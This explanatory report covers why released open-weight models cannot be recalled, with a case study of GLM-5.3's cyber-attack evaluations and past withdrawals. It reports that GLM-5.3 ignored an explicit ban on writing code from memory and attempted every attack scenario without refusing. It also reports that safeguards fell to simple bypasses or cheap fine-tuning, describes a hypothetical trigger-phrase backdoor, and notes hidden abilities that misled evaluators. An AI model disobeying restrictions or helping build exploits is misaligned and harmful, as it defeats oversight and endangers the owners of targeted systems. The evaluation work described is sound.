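# Warnings about released open-weight models that no one can recall

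## Open-weight models, and what counts as a dangerous finding about one

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer (the organisation that trained it) publishes its weights for anyone to download and run. The weights are the trained parameters, numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Llama 3.1 405B, which the American company Meta released in July 2024, has about 405 billion of them. Anyone who has the weights can copy the model, change it and pass it on. If someone discovers after the release that the model is dangerous, a warning won't remove the copies people already have. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, of a Brussels think tank, write in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that such models "come with no undo button". A developer can try to withdraw a model, which stops further supply, but nobody has the means to recall one, which would also require getting back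 or disabling existing copies.

There are many open-weight models, and the best are months behind the best closed models available to the public. Most developers publish on a model hub, a website where people upload and download models. The best known, Hugging Face, has more than 3 million models and more than 18 million users, according to Nvidia's chief executive (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. In cybersecurity, the lag is six to seven months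 (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Companies may have stronger models that they keep private, so open models could be further behind the true frontier. Still, if these lags hold, downloadable models will probably be able to do what public closed models can do today, including harmful things, within a year.

### What is in a release

A release on a hub is basically a folder of files. *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (2026) describes a typical one, which contains the weights, split across numbered files because they are large, a configuration file with the model's settings, some files for cutting text into units the model can process, and a README. The README serves as the model card, where the developer describes the model, its intended uses, its limitations and its test results. The card also names the licence, which sets the terms on which other people may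 use the model. People can still use a model in ways its licence prohibits. Özcan and colleagues mention the allegation that Meta's models were used in Chinese military work, which Meta's licence forbids.

People often call these models "open source", but that term traditionally means that the code, data and methods are public as well. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the standard definition requires.

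By contrast, some developers keep a model on their own machines, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Users send requests to the company's servers and get back only the answers. The company can monitor the traffic and ban accounts. It can also put a filter in front of the model, replace it with a retrained version or switch it off, and each of these changes reaches every user at once. If a tester reports on Monday that the model gives useful advice on nerve agents, users might have a patched version by Friday.

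None of this works on weights that somebody has already downloaded. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) describe models that people run on their own hardware as hard or impossible to monitor, and note that a malicious user can adapt one in private. Hardware requirements limit this somewhat. They estimate that Llama 3.1 405B, even at reduced numerical precision, needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000, not counting servers. Few people own such a machine, but many can rent one or pay a company to run the model for them, and some small models run on a personal computer.

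### Who is involved

Meta developed Llama 3.1 405B, and Hugging Face was one of the hubs for it. In 2025 Nvidia published an altered version, which made Nvidia the uploader of a derivative, a model made from a released one (the base model) by further training, merging, compression or other changes to the weights. An inference host runs a model on its own machines and offers paid or free access to it. The other parties are users, evaluators and regulators. Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards, and may be public bodies, companies or lone researchers.

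| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its training data, its own tests, download counts | Its own release page and its future models |
| Model hub | Files, accounts and download requests on its site | Pages and files on its site |
| Uploader of a derivative | The changes it made to the base model | Its own page and its later versions |
| Inference host | Requests and answers that pass through its machines | Which models it runs, for whom, behind which filters |
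| User | Whatever happens on their own computer | Their own copy |
| Evaluator | The results of its own tests | Nothing in the model, only what other people know about it |
| Regulator | What companies report, or what the law lets it demand | The legal duties of parties within its reach |

A hub's two main tools are takedown, which removes or disables a model's page and files, and gating, which requires users to identify themselves, accept terms or get approval before they can download. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* recommends gating for models with "dual-use concerns", meaning models that could be used for harm as well as good. Gating at least produces a list of names, though only of people who downloaded the model from that page.

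Without gating, the developer knows little about who has its model. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the hub counts a download each time someone requests certain files, usually the configuration file, and that the user's computer sends no extra information. Organisations on a paid plan can see daily totals, and for a further fee they can get a log of individual requests. According to *Publisher Analytics*, the log records the time, the country, the region or city, and an irreversibly scrambled code in place of the user's identity or internet address. A developer might therefore learn that someone in Lyon downloaded the model on a Tuesday but have no way to contact that person. The log also doesn't show whether that person gave the files to a colleague.

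Derivatives are even harder to track. A derivative's lineage, the record of which base model it came from, starts with what the uploader declares. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* guide describes a field for the base model, which the hub uses to link the derivative's page to the base model's, but the link is missing if the uploader leaves the field empty.

One company can have several of these roles. Nvidia has released more than 500 models on Hugging Face, some of them derivatives of other companies' work, and in September 2026 it agreed to buy the hub for about $12.9 billion. Once such a deal closes, a complaint about one of Nvidia's derivatives on Hugging Face would go to Nvidia as both the model's developer and the hub's owner.

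### Four kinds of dangerous finding

A dangerous finding is evidence that a released model has a harmful ability, weak safeguards, hidden malicious behaviour or unlawful training data. These differ in who gets hurt and who would want to cooperate, though people tend to lump them together as "the model is unsafe". One way to see the difference is to ask what the ideal response to each would be if recall were possible.

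A model has a harmful ability if it gives real help to someone who wants to do serious damage, for example by designing a pathogen or breaking into computers. GLM-5.3 recently turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, according to an October 2026 report on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. The ability is in the weights, so the ideal response is to get every copy back and release the model again only without the ability, if that is possible. But people who want to do damage with the model will not give up their copies, and a public warning may even do harm because they could learn from it which model to download.

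Safeguards are the training or filters that developers add to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. They are weak if a tester can easily get around them. If recall were possible, the developer would replace every copy with a better-protected one. How much this would achieve for open weights is debatable. Özcan and colleagues point out that anyone with the weights can remove safeguards at minimal cost by fine-tuning, which is further training on a little new data. Well-meaning users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they adapt a model for another purpose, and standard tests often miss the change. Better safeguards would protect ordinary users and the people around them but do little against a determined attacker. A report of weak safeguards is therefore about as serious as what the model can do without them.

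Hidden malicious behaviour is a different matter because the victim is the user. Suppose someone has trained a model to write good code unless the request contains a certain phrase, in which case it inserts a security hole. The ideal response, like a recall of cars with bad brakes, would be to tell everyone who has the model or a derivative of it, disable the copies, and supply a clean version. Most owners would gladly comply, but they would be hard to reach because of the scrambled logs discussed earlier.

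Finally, a developer may have trained a model on material it had no right to hold or use, such as private medical records or images of child abuse. The ideal response is to destroy all copies of the model and train it again without the material. But the harm falls on the people in the data, who may never have heard of the model, and users have little reason of their own to delete a model that works fine for them. Outsiders will also struggle to discover the problem because developers rarely publish their training data.

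### Why findings come late

It would be much better to learn all of this before the release. One reason people often don't is that, until the weights are out, outside evaluators can test only what the developer lets them test. Afterwards anyone can retrain the model, strip its safeguards, examine its internals and run as many attempts as they can pay for. Serious outside testing therefore tends to start only when it can no longer affect the release. What developers do before release varies a lot. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta released what were then its most advanced open models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. They warn that a released model may cross a dangerous threshold without anyone noticing until someone has misused it.

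The other reason is that methods improve while the weights stay the same. A test measures what the tester can get out of a model with the techniques available at the time, and the history of Llama 3.1 405B shows how much that can change. When it was released in July 2024, it was an ordinary chat model, 71 days behind the best closed models by Raschka's count. Later that year OpenAI introduced o1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI did not share the method, but other researchers had versions of it within months.

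One of these took only 26 minutes of training on 16 H100 chips. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 hard questions with worked reasoning from a Google model and used them to train an existing open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition for strong high school students rose from 26.7% to 50%, and to 56.7% when they also controlled how long the model worked on a problem, for instance by adding the word "Wait" when it would otherwise have stopped. The model is less than a tenth of the size of Llama 3.1 405B, so the experiment does not prove that 1,000 examples would have been enough for Llama.

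The tested case for Llama took far more work. *Llama-Nemotron* (Bercovich, Levy et al., 2025) describes how a team at Nvidia compressed the 405-billion-parameter model to 253 billion, trained it on about 33 million examples, and then had it practise on automatically graded science and mathematics problems. That last stage took about 140,000 chip-hours, or about ten days on 576 chips. The original Llama scored 0% on the 2025 edition of the same competition, and the derivative scored 72.5%. On PhD-level science questions, the score rose from 43.4% to 76%, compared with about 70% for human experts. By April 2025, nine months after Meta's release, an independent ranking listed the derivative as the most capable open model. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin et al., 2025), from that August, describes another reasoning model built from Llama 3.1 405B, with about 5 million examples and roughly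 two weeks on 192 newer chips.

The Qwen result suggests that a model can have a lot of ability that it doesn't normally show, because 1,000 examples are too few to teach much mathematics. It is less clear whether Llama already had the ability seen in Nvidia's derivative. Much of Nvidia's reasoning data came from another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, and the team found that coding scores kept rising with more data, so some of the ability probably came from that data. But one result supports the view that a model can have hidden ability. With identical weights, the finished derivative scores 72.5% on the 2025 competition if the user switches on its reasoning mode with a short instruction, and 16.7% with the mode off. An evaluator who did not know about the instruction would have badly underrated the model.

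The answer may not matter much to a developer deciding on a release, because either way the published weights were the starting point and Meta could not take them back. Mathematics is harmless, but a test for help with pathogens or hacking has the same limit, and a clean result in July can be out of date by the next spring.

### Who owns a finding

The manufacturer of a car with bad brakes typically has a legal duty to fix them and enough information about the buyers to try. The owner of a finding is likewise the party with both the duty and the power to act on it. Both are needed, because a party without the power can do little more than apologize, and a party without the duty acts only if it chooses to.

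When an open-weight model is found to be dangerous, the duty to act and the power to act can easily fall to different parties, and there may be no one who has both. The evaluator who makes the finding cannot change the model. The developer seems the natural party to respond, but it mostly lost its power over the weights when it published them. A hub can take down a page and an inference host can stop running the model, but each controls only its own machines, and it is unclear whether either has to act. A user has complete power over one copy but may be the person the warning is about.

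## GLM-5.3: findings published after the weights were out

In August 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3, a model with 753 billion parameters that is unusually good at attacking software. Z.ai knew about this danger, announced it and delayed the release because of it. By the end of October four outside organisations had tested the model and published their findings, all after Z.ai had released the weights.

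### Z.ai's announcement and the two-week delay

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code that uses it. Defenders also look for vulnerabilities to fix them, and write exploits to check how serious they are. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. On 14 August, the company warned that the model had become so good at finding and exploiting them that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

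Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that the model's cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" during training. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai rewarded the model for finding flaws, and its skill at building exploits then grew further than the company had intended.

Z.ai published its own scores with the announcement. GLM-5.3 got 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming vulnerabilities. Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations because of its hacking ability, got 83.8%. GLM-5.3 was weaker at turning flaws into attacks, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench against 78% for Mythos 5, according to the Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen. Its predecessor GLM-5.2, released in June, had scored 24.4%.

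Three of the later testers also used ExploitBench. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes the test. The model gets a flawed version of V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and the patch that fixes the flaw. It then has to write the most powerful exploit it can. The test covers 41 flaws and checks for 16 capabilities on each, ranging from crashing the program to arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code they like. A score of 54.4% means that the model achieved a little over half of the 16 capabilities per flaw on average.

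Z.ai, the developer, told the public about the dangerous ability two weeks before the weights were due. The public did not yet know whether the company's numbers were right or whether the safeguards would hold.

Z.ai had outside help testing GLM-5.3. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists researchers at Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security firms, including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. They used the model to find 2,436 confirmed vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. These findings are valuable to the projects' maintainers and show what the model can do, but they are little evidence of whether it would refuse to do the same for a criminal. The model card reports results on 16 tests, none of which measures safeguards.

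During the delay, people could already use GLM-5.3 on Z.ai's servers. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that Z.ai would at first limit the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to selected partners and verified users. Z.ai could not keep that restriction in place after releasing the weights.

One public warning came before Z.ai released the full weights. On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". But Brockman helps run a competing company, and he linked to Z.ai's own launch page. Later that month, Z.ai released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, with the full weights still to come.

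If Z.ai kept to its timetable, the full weights came out around 28 August, and the day counts below start from that date. Z.ai had not named a licence at launch, though GLM-5.2 has the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. The model's Hugging Face page was up by 6 September. It has shown 410,074 downloads in one month, 37 compressed versions and three versions that other people had trained further. The number of people with a copy could be much lower than the download count, but it is still too many to track down.

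### The first month: CAISI and Anthropic

CAISI published first, on 17 September, about 20 days after the release. It described GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model so far for cybersecurity tasks and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading US systems, according to the Reuters report *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026).

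How people can use the model at the end of the four months matters more to a defender than the length of the margin. Anthropic had given its first model of this kind, Claude Mythos Preview, only to trusted defenders, to give them a head start before attackers had anything similar. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after announcing the model, Anthropic judged that the head start was over.

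On 29 September, 32 days after GLM-5.3's release, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compared the model with Mythos Preview. The technology blogger Vonk (2026) sets out the figures in *Open weights, no brakes*. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a gap that could easily be chance. In a second test of 100 tasks based on open-source programs, GLM-5.3 fully hijacked the program in 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and an older Claude model, Opus 4.6, never did.

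Anthropic also ran a test closer to real use. A researcher gave GLM-5.3 a copy of a popular browser and let it work for a day, spending less than an hour on the task themselves. The model found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that reads files from a visitor's computer.

Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. Fasano and colleagues report that the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. According to Vonk, removing GLM-5.3's safeguards altogether costs about $1,200, a small fraction of what the hardware needed to run a model of this size costs.

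Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which is a reason to read its report carefully. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and a cheap open rival with poor safeguards is a good argument for buying them. The finding that helps its business most, the comparison between GLM-5.3's safeguards and Claude's, comes from Anthropic alone. The figures on ability are easier to trust, because a company gains little from announcing that a downloadable model nearly matches one it had thought too dangerous for general release, and because other testers have since measured the same thing.

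### Two months on: Irregular and Japan's AI Safety Institute

Irregular, an AI security research firm, published its own results by 29 October, about 62 days after the release. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how Irregular took the official weights and tested the model on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. Each scenario was a series of dependent steps in a simulated network, and the model had to choose a route, carry out the steps and recover when something failed. It completed three of the 13 at least once and refused none. This was Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, although the scenarios were not identical.

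In another Irregular exercise, the model had to find flaws deliberately put into open-source code, and it often remembered the original. Code from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. In a further test, the model repeatedly wrote out code from memory even though Irregular had explicitly forbidden it. Some of the model's apparent skill at finding flaws may therefore be familiarity with well-known code. The distinction may not matter to an attacker, since much of the software they would want to break into contains the same code.

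Japan's AI Safety Institute published its evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 30 October, 63 days after the model's release. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) describes it in detail. On 2 October, the institute had reported that the ability to write advanced exploits had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It based that conclusion on GLM-5.2, though GLM-5.3 had already been out for five weeks.

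The institute nearly underestimated GLM-5.3 as well. In the first run on ExploitBench, the model averaged 0.61 points out of 16, worse than GLM-5.2. The institute checked the logs and found that the model had never submitted anything to the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. It changed three settings related to the model's reasoning mode and access to its own earlier reasoning, then ran the test again. GLM-5.3 then averaged 8.34 points, against 3.37 for GLM-5.2 and 5.22 for Claude Opus 4.8. It reached the most advanced level on eight flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.8 and none for GLM-5.2. The estimated usage fee for all 41 tasks was $679.

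If the institute had stopped after the first run, it would have told defenders that the new model was much weaker than the old one. The reasoning mode of Nvidia's Llama derivative could have misled evaluators in a similar way.

| Tester | Attempts at each flaw | GLM-5.3's average score on ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, August | 3, results combined | 54.4% |
| CAISI, September | 3, best one counted | about 61% |
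| Japan's institute, first run | 1 | 3.8% |
| Japan's institute, corrected run | 1 | 52.1% |

Apart from the failed run, these scores are close, and the highest comes from a tester that gave the model three tries and kept the best result. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China over AI, and Z.ai sells the model. Japan's institute has less reason to favour either side, and its score was nearly the same as Z.ai's, so the ability is probably real.

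Z.ai measured 54.4% before the release, and testers measured about the same or more afterwards, which suggests that the two-week delay did little to reduce the score. Z.ai may have strengthened the model's safeguards in those two weeks, but Irregular met no refusals when it ran attack scenarios on the released weights.

### Who received the warnings, and what they did

The clearest advice in these reports was for organisations considering GLM-5.3, although Z.ai was best placed to fix the safeguards in its next model. Irregular told these organisations to test how reliably the model obeys restrictions before giving it more access, and to monitor its reasoning as well as its answers. These steps may protect a company from the copy it runs, but they do nothing about copies run by criminals.

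Japan's institute wrote for security teams, who usually have more software flaws to fix than time to fix them. They decide what to patch first by how severe a flaw is and whether anyone is already exploiting it. The institute proposed that they also consider whether a new model has become able to exploit it. If one has, the institute suggested that teams check whether they use the affected software, whether outsiders can reach it and whether they have installed the patch. The institute acknowledged that it had not tested whether this leads to better decisions, but teams can follow the advice without the cooperation of Z.ai or anyone who has the weights.

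The other two reports mostly describe the danger. Anthropic judged that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, but noted that defenders can also benefit from the model. CAISI's reports present measurements. Its stated aims for the GLM-5.2 report were to assess the model and compare it with earlier ones, and it left readers to decide what to do with the results.

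Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Irregular's findings. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Reuters that he expected China's leading AI laboratories to introduce corrective measures. Those would help with future models, but GLM-5.3 was still available to download at the end of October. The US and Japanese governments' only known involvement in the case is the testing their institutes did.

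Altered copies of GLM-5.3 with weaker safeguards were on Hugging Face within weeks of the release. In early October, Hugging Face took down one whose uploader had openly advertised it for offensive cyber operations, which the hub's rules forbid. Other unrestricted models from the same uploader stayed up, including another version of GLM-5.3, according to the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, a summary of an investigation by the publication Transformer. The takedown came shortly after Anthropic's report, though 何 does not connect the two.

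It is unclear why Hugging Face removed that copy and left the others. The obvious difference is the advertising, which is easy to change. A derivative with a bland description can be just as useful to an attacker as one promoted for hacking. Anyone with the skill can also recreate the removed copy as long as the original weights are available.

### Two earlier assessments

The evaluators were late in this case, but two other assessments from the same summer suggest that an earlier evaluation alone might not have solved the problem.

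Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI's report on it is dated 8 July, 22 days later, but quotes Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so CAISI probably published it at least a month after the release. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and that its cyber abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6 from February. Similarly, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

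To test GLM-5.2's safeguards, CAISI sent the model 30 requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the model refused most of them. It refused none of 10 ExploitBench tasks, which involve building real exploits but have no openly malicious purpose. The safeguards apparently responded more to how a request sounded than to what the work could do. CAISI called its results a lower limit on how easy misuse would be, since it had not tried removing the safeguards.

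This public report on the weakness came too late for GLM-5.2, but Z.ai had it for about six weeks, from the middle of July, before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. The new model uses the same base model and differs only in its later training. Two months after the release, Irregular again found that a Z.ai model would attempt every attack it was given. Perhaps Z.ai tried to fix the problem and failed, or perhaps it thought that safeguards on open weights were not worth much effort. Z.ai did make one change, publishing several cyber scores for GLM-5.3 after publishing none for GLM-5.2.

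The other assessment was published before the weights were due. The Chinese company Moonshot AI made its model Kimi K3 available on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American institutes jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws. The most capable models achieved it on 20 of them on average. The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, in a 32-step sequence that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average and finished once in 10 attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

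Moonshot released the weights anyway, and by late August *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* called Kimi K3 the leading open-weight model. The institutes' page, updated on 12 August, mentions no change to Moonshot's plans. Their assessment did not recommend delaying the weights or repairing the safeguards, and its main result was fairly reassuring. The DeepLearning.AI article cited it as evidence that the alarm about open models might be exaggerated. Kimi K3 is therefore a weak test of whether an early warning can stop a release, and nobody knows what Moonshot would have done if the institutes had found abilities like those of GLM-5.3.

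Kimi K3's preliminary test shows that outsiders can test a model in a week, before its weights are out. They could run only a limited set of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. For GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers instead of using Z.ai's service. It warned that tests through a company's service could give different results, especially on safeguards. Testing the downloaded weights is the better way to learn what everyone else will get, but it cannot begin until the release. GLM-5.3 was available on Z.ai's servers from 14 August, so a quick preliminary test like Kimi K3's may have been possible before the weights came out.

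### From test results to real attacks

These results come from controlled tests, which are easier than attacks on real targets. ExploitBench runs V8 by itself, but a real browser has further layers of protection, so an exploit that works in the test would not be enough to take over someone's computer. The test also uses known flaws, and 日本時事新聞 reports that the Japanese institute cautioned that the model may have seen fixes or even finished exploits for them in training. The simulated network that the British and American institutes used for Kimi K3 had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Anthropic's day-long session with the browser is stronger evidence of a real threat, because the bugs were new and the final attack could read a visitor's files.

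Tests can also be wrong in the other direction, as the Japanese institute's first run was. The institute points out that attackers can choose their own tools and settings and try as often as they like.

Neither Irregular's results nor the Japanese institute's describe an actual attack with GLM-5.3. The Japanese report mentions cases in which attackers installed open-weight models on hijacked cloud machines, but 日本時事新聞 does not name the models. It would be hard to know if GLM-5.3 were among them, because an attacker with a private copy leaves no record with Z.ai and the victim may see only the break-in.

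## Why a developer cannot withdraw a released model

If Z.ai had decided at the end of October that it should never have published GLM-5.3, it could have deleted the model's Hugging Face page in a minute. That would have stopped new downloads from the page, but it would not have removed the copies people had made over the previous two months.

### Where the copies go

A release starts as one set of files on a page the developer controls. Within hours, copies can exist in several other places where the developer has less control.

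| Where the copy is | Can the developer see it? | Can the developer reach the holder? | Can the developer disable it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own page on a hub | Yes | Yes, it is the holder | Yes |
| A private computer | Only as part of a download count | Rarely, unless the page was gated | No |
| Someone else's page on a hub | Yes, if it looks | Usually, through the hub | No, but it can ask the hub |
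| A peer-to-peer network | It can see that the files are circulating | Rarely | No |
| A compressed version | Only if someone uploads it | Sometimes, through the hub | No, but it can ask the hub |
| Inside another company's product | Only if the company mentions it | Only if it knows the company | No |

Downloading a model puts a complete, working copy on someone else's computer. The program that runs the weights often comes from someone other than the developer, and once both are on the computer, the model can run without an internet connection. If the developer later deletes the original download page, that copy still works.

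Anyone with a copy of the model can upload it again under their own name, which creates a mirror. People also share models over peer-to-peer networks such as BitTorrent, where users fetch pieces of a file from one another's computers. A developer can ask the hub to remove a mirror, but a peer-to-peer network has no central host to ask, and the files stay available as long as some users keep sharing them.

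Compression makes copies harder to find. The usual method, quantization, stores each parameter less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. A model the size of GLM-5.3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 380 gigabytes at 4 bits. The compressed model behaves much like the original, but its file contents are different. The easiest way to search for copies of a file is by its hash, a short code computed from the contents, and changing even one number changes the hash. A search for the hashes of GLM-5.3's original files would therefore miss all 37 compressed versions on Hugging Face.

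Copies inside products may be the hardest to notice. If a company builds a model into a customer service tool without telling its customers which model it is, they would have no reason to connect a warning about the model with the tool. *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that altered models are also difficult to monitor unless whoever altered them uploads the result.

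A developer could instead publish a safer version and hope that people switch. Phone manufacturers build in a way to deliver security fixes, but a folder of weights has no such channel. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that a developer cannot make users install a patch, and that people who want to exploit a flaw have good reason to keep the version that has it. Honest users may also be slow to switch, because a business would have to retest its product with the new model, and anyone who has built a derivative would have to rebuild it.

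### Three withdrawals and what survived them

On 15 April 2024, a Microsoft research team announced WizardLM-2, a family of chat models, the largest of which had 141 billion parameters. Within hours, Microsoft tried to withdraw the models by deleting them from Hugging Face and from GitHub, a site for sharing code. The team then apologised in a post, which Android Authority reproduces, saying it had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxicity, such as insults, threats and sexually explicit text.

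Nobody had found anything wrong with WizardLM-2. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded it and put it back on both sites. On 26 April, the GitHub user ethanc8 (2024) posted a list of copies in *Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models* and asked other people to add to it, but warned of not having checked whether the copies matched the originals. After a developer withdraws a model, anyone who still wants it has to get it from a stranger, who could have altered it.

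The withdrawal also made the model more popular. OctoAI, an inference host that had started offering WizardLM-2 just before Microsoft withdrew it, described people on Reddit clamouring for a model they presumed was toxic. OctoAI kept it running and arranged for the testing company Vijil to check it for toxicity that week. On 9,900 prompts, WizardLM-2 scored 98.33 out of 100 for avoiding toxic output, compared with 89.46 for its base model, Mixtral 8x22B. On the 50 prompts designed as attacks, it scored 96 and the base model scored 100. OctoAI was offering the model to customers, so it had an interest in a good result. But outsiders ran a version of the missing test within days, which suggests that delaying the release by less than a week might have avoided the episode.

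More than two years after Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2, people were still downloading it. In July 2026, one copy on Hugging Face, *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month. Its model card repeats Microsoft's launch announcement and does not mention the missed test. Inference hosts also kept offering the model. OpenRouter is a service that passes users' requests to many hosts, and its *WizardLM-2 8x22B* page shows that the last of them stopped offering the model on 18 November 2026, 31 months after the withdrawal.

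Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, was created by Runway, a New York company, with computing power paid for by Stability AI. Its training data came from LAION-5B, an index of more than 5 billion online images with captions. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. He compared images in the index with records of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM), partly by matching hashes, and found many hundreds of abuse images.

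The nonprofit behind LAION-5B took the index down immediately, but the models trained on it remained available. Thiel wanted them removed too. He argued that legitimate platforms could stop offering versions of Stable Diffusion for download, particularly those that lacked safeguards and were often used to make abusive images (Fortune, 2023).

The model nevertheless stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. By then Stability AI had released safer versions trained on filtered data. Yet people downloaded version 1.5 more than 6 million times in one month of 2024, making it the most popular image generator on the site, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Even if many of those were repeat downloads, the number makes it hard to conclude that publishing a better version draws people away from the old one.

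In August 2024 David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, asked Runway why the model was still publicly available. Runway deleted the model's page days later. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, the company called the deletion a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer actively maintained. The statement did not mention abuse images.

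Nobody else involved took responsibility for the model. Stability AI told IEEE Spectrum's contributors that it had neither released nor maintained version 1.5, and Hugging Face told them that it had not removed the page. Eight months after the Stanford report, Civitai, a hub popular with people who make images, still hosted the model and hundreds of derivatives. Its spokesperson said the company did not know what data the model was trained on and would take it down only if there was evidence of misuse.

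An archive copy is now on Hugging Face, and its page links to a file described as having the same hash as Runway's original. People who follow old instructions to the deleted page can find a copy without learning why the page disappeared. A user called aki0327 got an error message there, assumed the licence agreement was the problem, and asked for help on the Hugging Face forum. Someone replied by pointing to another page with the same content. A case study published by Partnership on AI (2024) reported that models based on version 1.5 were still the most popular for making abuse images in dark web communities in November 2024, three months after Runway's deletion.

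Google only partly withdrew Gemma, its family of small open-weight models. In the autumn of 2025, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out and building with its models, after US senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had made up a rape accusation against her, as eWeek's *Google Pulls Gemma AI After Senator Blackburn Alleges Defamation* (2025) reported. Developers could still use the model through Google's programming interface, and Google said it had never meant Gemma to answer consumers' factual questions, according to Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025).

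In a second letter, Blackburn (2025) objected that Google had not contained the model, because developers had already put the same weights into hundreds of applications. She was right, but she also demanded that Google shut its models down until it could control them, and Google could shut down only the models on its own servers. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, called the demand an overreaction. It also found that Gemma gave nearly identical answers about several Democratic senators, which is evidence against Blackburn's charge of political bias, though the answers were still false.

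Developers rarely withdraw published weights on safety grounds, and there seems to be no well-documented case from 2026. GLM-5.3 remained available after four outside evaluations.

### The licence as a way to recall a model

A developer that cannot reach a copy of its model may still have some legal power over the person who holds it. Downloaders get the weights under a licence, and some licences let the developer end a user's permission or restrict how people use the model. The extent of this power depends on the licence the developer chose at release.

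| Licence | A model released under it | When the developer can step in | What it asks of holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | GLM-5.2 | It has no clause on this | To keep the copyright notice |
| Apache 2.0 | WizardLM-2 | Its copyright grant is expressly irrevocable | To keep the notices |
| Llama 3 licence | Llama 3 | After a breach | To stop using the model and delete it after termination |
| OpenRAIL-M | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | When someone's use breaks the licence | To make reasonable efforts to use the latest version |
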